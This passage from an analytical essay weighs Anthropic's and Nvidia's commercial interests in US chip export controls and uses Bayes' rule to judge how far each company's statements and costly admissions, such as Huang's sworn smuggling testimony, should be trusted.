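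Chip controls don't affect K3 itself, because Moonshot has already trained it and Amazon can run it in American data centres. The controls could weaken or delay K3's successors and limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve from their own chips. The controls therefore benefit Anthropic commercially, but with a delay. Anthropic would probably gain sooner from a crackdown on distillation. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns that copying could help competitors launch products at lower cost.

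A ban also leaves more chips for everyone else. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) attributes Anthropic's position partly to a desire to keep chips in the United States to ensure a steady supply. Anthropic spent about $7.8 billion, or 48% of its revenue, on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If Chinese demand had raised those costs by 5%, Anthropic would have paid about $390 million more, a quarter of its adjusted operating profit for the period.

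That estimate may be too high, because Anthropic buys most of its compute under long contracts and much of that compute doesn't use Nvidia chips. 虎嗅网 lists agreements of about $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Still, a large Chinese order for Nvidia chips could also make Google's and Amazon's own chips scarcer, because all three companies' chips need some of the same factories and memory.

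Anthropic's legal form is supposed to limit the influence of profit. According to the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose, and its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. This lets Amodei put policy ahead of profit, but it doesn't show that he does.

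### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia has a financial stake in both labs that want to restrict its sales. In September 2025 it announced it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems, and in February 2026 it settled on $30 billion. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of compute from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia chips.

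Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, so it benefits when they beat their Chinese competitors. It also supplies them with chips and can decide who gets new ones first, so a lab that lobbies against Nvidia risks losing early access. OpenAI has more to lose from this than Anthropic, which may be one reason OpenAI went quiet about the chip bills for part of 2026.

But Anthropic also relies partly on Nvidia. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, Anthropic has a deal worth up to $45 billion for capacity at Colossus, a data centre full of Nvidia chips, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Having Google and Amazon as alternative suppliers reduces the risk of antagonising Nvidia but doesn't eliminate it. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic and compete with Nvidia in AI chips, but they gain little from the controls as chip designers because the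 controls also apply to their own advanced chips.

### How to discount an interested claim

If a company such as Anthropic profits from claiming that compute decides who leads in AI, that changes how much we learn from the company making the claim, but not whether the claim is true.

Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a statement. For someone who starts at even odds, the rule is:

belief after the statement = T / (T + F)

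Here T is the probability that the company would make the statement if it were true, and F is the probability that the company would do so if the statement were false.

Suppose a company profits from a claim, and would make it with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.80 if it were false. A reader who thought the claim 50% likely would, on hearing the company make it, raise that to 0.95 / 1.75, or about 54%. Now suppose the claim hurts the company's business. The company might make it with probability 0.50 if it were true, since it could also keep quiet, but only 0.05 if it were false. The reader would then go from 50% to 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%.

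In the first case, the statement is nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't count against the claim. A reader whose confidence in a claim drops from 50% to 30% because Nvidia made it has discounted it twice, once for Nvidia's interest and again out of distrust. Their confidence should return to roughly the level the other evidence supports.

Repetition doesn't help much either, because the same interest leads Huang to make each statement. Ten independent statements of the first kind would raise belief to 85%, but ten interviews in which he says that the controls failed aren't independent, so they provide little more evidence than one.

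The discount also applies only to claims that rest on a company's word, not to arguments that outsiders can check. Anyone can use trade statistics to check Amodei's reasoning about the limits of smuggling, so his stake in the answer hardly matters. But outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for its count of 16 million suspicious exchanges with Claude, so the discount applies there.

Companies with a stake in the outcome can also mislead without saying anything false. A reader could confirm every figure Chhabra gives on energy, talent and compute and still get an incomplete picture, because he left out methods.

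A company's decision not to publish data can also be evidence. Anthropic says that compute helps it find better methods, and it could presumably estimate how much from its own records of experiments. Suppose there were a 50% chance it would publish that estimate if the effect were large, and a 10% chance if it were small. A reader who began 50% confident that the effect is large should then drop to 36% if Anthropic publishes nothing. But a lab has good commercial reasons to keep its research records secret whatever they show, so both chances may be lower. If they were 10% and 2%, the reader's confidence would fall only to 48%.

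### Which statements were costly

A statement against interest deserves extra weight only if the speaker actually lost something by making it. The table applies this rule to five candidate statements. The probabilities are guesses, and each row starts at even odds.

| Statement or action | What it is evidence for | T | F | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang wants America to have the most advanced chips | Compute matters to a lead | 0.90 | 0.80 | 53% |
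| Anthropic praises Chinese researchers | Chinese know-how is strong | 0.80 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers | Anthropic believes its warnings about China | 0.50 | 0.15 | 77% |
| Anthropic concedes that Chinese labs lack capital | Controls explain only part of China's compute shortage | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% |
| Huang admits smuggling under oath | Smugglers took Nvidia chips to China | 0.70 | 0.02 | 97% |

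Huang gave up almost nothing by saying he wants America to have more of the best chips, because this also amounts to asking Nvidia's largest customers to buy more from Nvidia, even though it sounds like a concession to Anthropic.

Praising Chinese talent doesn't hurt Anthropic's interests much either. Anthropic is admitting to investors that it has capable rivals, but the praise also supports the policy it wants, because the better Chinese researchers are, the more chips appear to be the only thing holding them back. Huang praises the same researchers to argue that the controls are futile. Because each side has its own use for the claim, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

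#### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions, wherever those companies operate. Chhabra told senators that no other frontier AI company had done this. Amodei later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

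A cost of $300 million would be 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. If those customers' spending had grown as fast as the company's total revenue, they would now be paying about $3 billion a year. That is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic also benefits, because the ban makes it harder for Chinese labs to copy Claude and makes the company's case in Washington more credible. However, Zhou reports that Anthropic admits in the prospectus that third parties have got around its access controls.

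The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China, but it isn't evidence that compute decides who leads in AI, because Anthropic could sincerely fear Chinese AI and still be wrong about what holds Chinese AI back.

Anthropic's spending on compute is more relevant. It has committed more than 110 times its annual revenue to compute, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought better methods would soon make chips unimportant. But much of that compute will serve customers, so the commitments also reflect how much Anthropic expects to sell.

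#### Admitting that smugglers had Nvidia chips

Huang's admission that Nvidia chips were smuggled into China hurt his company. Nvidia's shares fell 2.5% the day after his closed-door interview with House members, amid worries that his testimony would increase support for oversight of chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026). He had little reason to invent the smuggling, so F is very low.

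He was also under heavy pressure. TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales* reported that in June he had turned down Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify under oath and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead. Chief executives often decline such invitations. But by December he was answering questions under oath, and prosecutors already had a guilty plea in the Super Micro case, so another denial would have been dangerous and hard to believe. The admission may even have limited the damage, because it let him offer to work with Congress on compliance.

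Accounts of the House interview differ. Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) quotes Meeks as saying Huang had conceded that Nvidia chips were diverted, but The Korea Times reported that Meeks said the chips were "not necessarily" Nvidia's. Huang's Senate testimony removed the doubt about whether they were Nvidia's.

The pressure doesn't make the admission less believable, since it makes an admission more likely if the smuggling happened but not much more likely if it didn't. But the admission adds little to what prosecutors and trade data had already shown. Someone who was 95% sure of the smuggling beforehand would end up 99.8% sure.

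The admission is more useful for judging Huang's other statements. In his earlier denials, which were not under oath, he, or Nvidia on his behalf, confidently told the public something convenient and false. Huang may not have known it was false, but F depends only on whether he would make the statement. One case isn't enough to estimate F precisely, but it suggests that F is high for his unsworn claims about the Chinese market.

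### What the companies tell investors

Companies have different reasons to slant what they tell regulators and what they tell investors, so comparing those statements can show which claims change with the audience. Investors can also sue over misleading statements, which makes a prospectus more reliable than an interview for figures but less useful for risks. Lawyers list almost every possible danger, because leaving one out could bring a lawsuit and including one does very little harm. Under the method above, T and F are therefore both close to 1 for a warning in a list of risks.

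Anthropic gives Washington and investors much the same account of copying by competitors, but different accounts of chip controls. It tells Washington that the controls are the best way to protect the American lead. Zhou reports that the prospectus lists them as a risk, because they have already affected where chips go and could change the price of compute. Both accounts can be true. The prospectus also warns that strict Western regulation could let competitors in less regulated places move faster, although Amodei has asked for laws that would slow American labs down.

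Mowshowitz found a sharper tension between Anthropic's business plan and the speed limits on AI self-improvement that Amodei asked for in November. By his reading, the plan is mainly to have Anthropic's AI improve itself, and the prospectus says that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei can reconcile the two if the limits bind every competitor, and Mowshowitz says that Anthropic won't slow down alone. But American law can't bind Chinese labs, so the speed limits would give Anthropic a stronger commercial reason to want chip controls, which would slow the competitors that the law didn't reach.

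Nvidia's two accounts are less consistent with each other. Huang told Patel that China already had enough compute and that most advances in AI came from algorithms. He told investors in Nvidia's November 2025 results that demand for compute "keeps accelerating and compounding" in both training and inference. If American labs still find it worth buying so much more compute, it is hard to see why more would make no difference to Chinese labs.

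Nvidia has backed what it tells investors with its own money. Secwatch.observer reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, even though its forecasts exclude Chinese data centres. These commitments deserve more weight than Huang's remarks to Patel, because Nvidia would lose heavily if demand stopped growing. They are evidence that its managers expect extra compute to stay valuable, which is closer to Anthropic's view than to Huang's case against controls.

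Nvidia is more consistent about Huawei. It names Huawei as a competitor in its annual reports, and Huang told senators that restrictions could give Huawei an opening. He is warning about competition that could take years to arrive, so Nvidia's record profits without China don't refute him. But they do make it hard to argue that the controls have already seriously harmed Nvidia.

### The charge that Anthropic wants protection

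Chinese state media accuse Anthropic of using national security to shield its business. After Amodei's September essay, the Global Times interviewed several Chinese experts for an article that People's Daily Online republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, said that Chinese open-source models were challenging Anthropic on cost and performance, and that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that if governments think AI will decide the fate of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure", which makes it harder to compete with and raises its valuation.

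Liu's point has become more relevant since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. But the Global Times has an interest too, because it belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and the controls are aimed at China, so its accusation should be discounted as much as Anthropic's defence.

Some Americans who don't share that interest agree with the accusation. Mueller blames the controls partly on "corporate rent-seeking" and on lobbying by a few large American companies that want protection from foreign competitors. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic, according to a BBC report that People's Daily Online quotes.

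Amodei had answered part of this charge in his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He wrote that export controls were not a way to "duck the competition" and that American companies would still need better models than Chinese ones. He replied again that October, after David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing Chinese-controlled customers, and said that harming start-ups would make no sense for a company that sells to so many of them.

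His point about revenue is only a partial answer, because a company can turn away some customers and still gain more from having weaker competitors. If the controls let Anthropic charge 10% more than it otherwise could, that would have been worth over $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, several times the revenue it says it gave up.

The timing of Anthropic's position is some evidence that it is sincere. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure its AI supply chain, including chips, and keep the technology away from bad actors. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million, and no Chinese model was taking its customers. He might have foreseen the competition, but the simpler explanation is that he already held the view and it later became profitable. Huang's position can't be tested this way, because Nvidia was already selling billions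 of dollars' worth of chips to China when the controls began.
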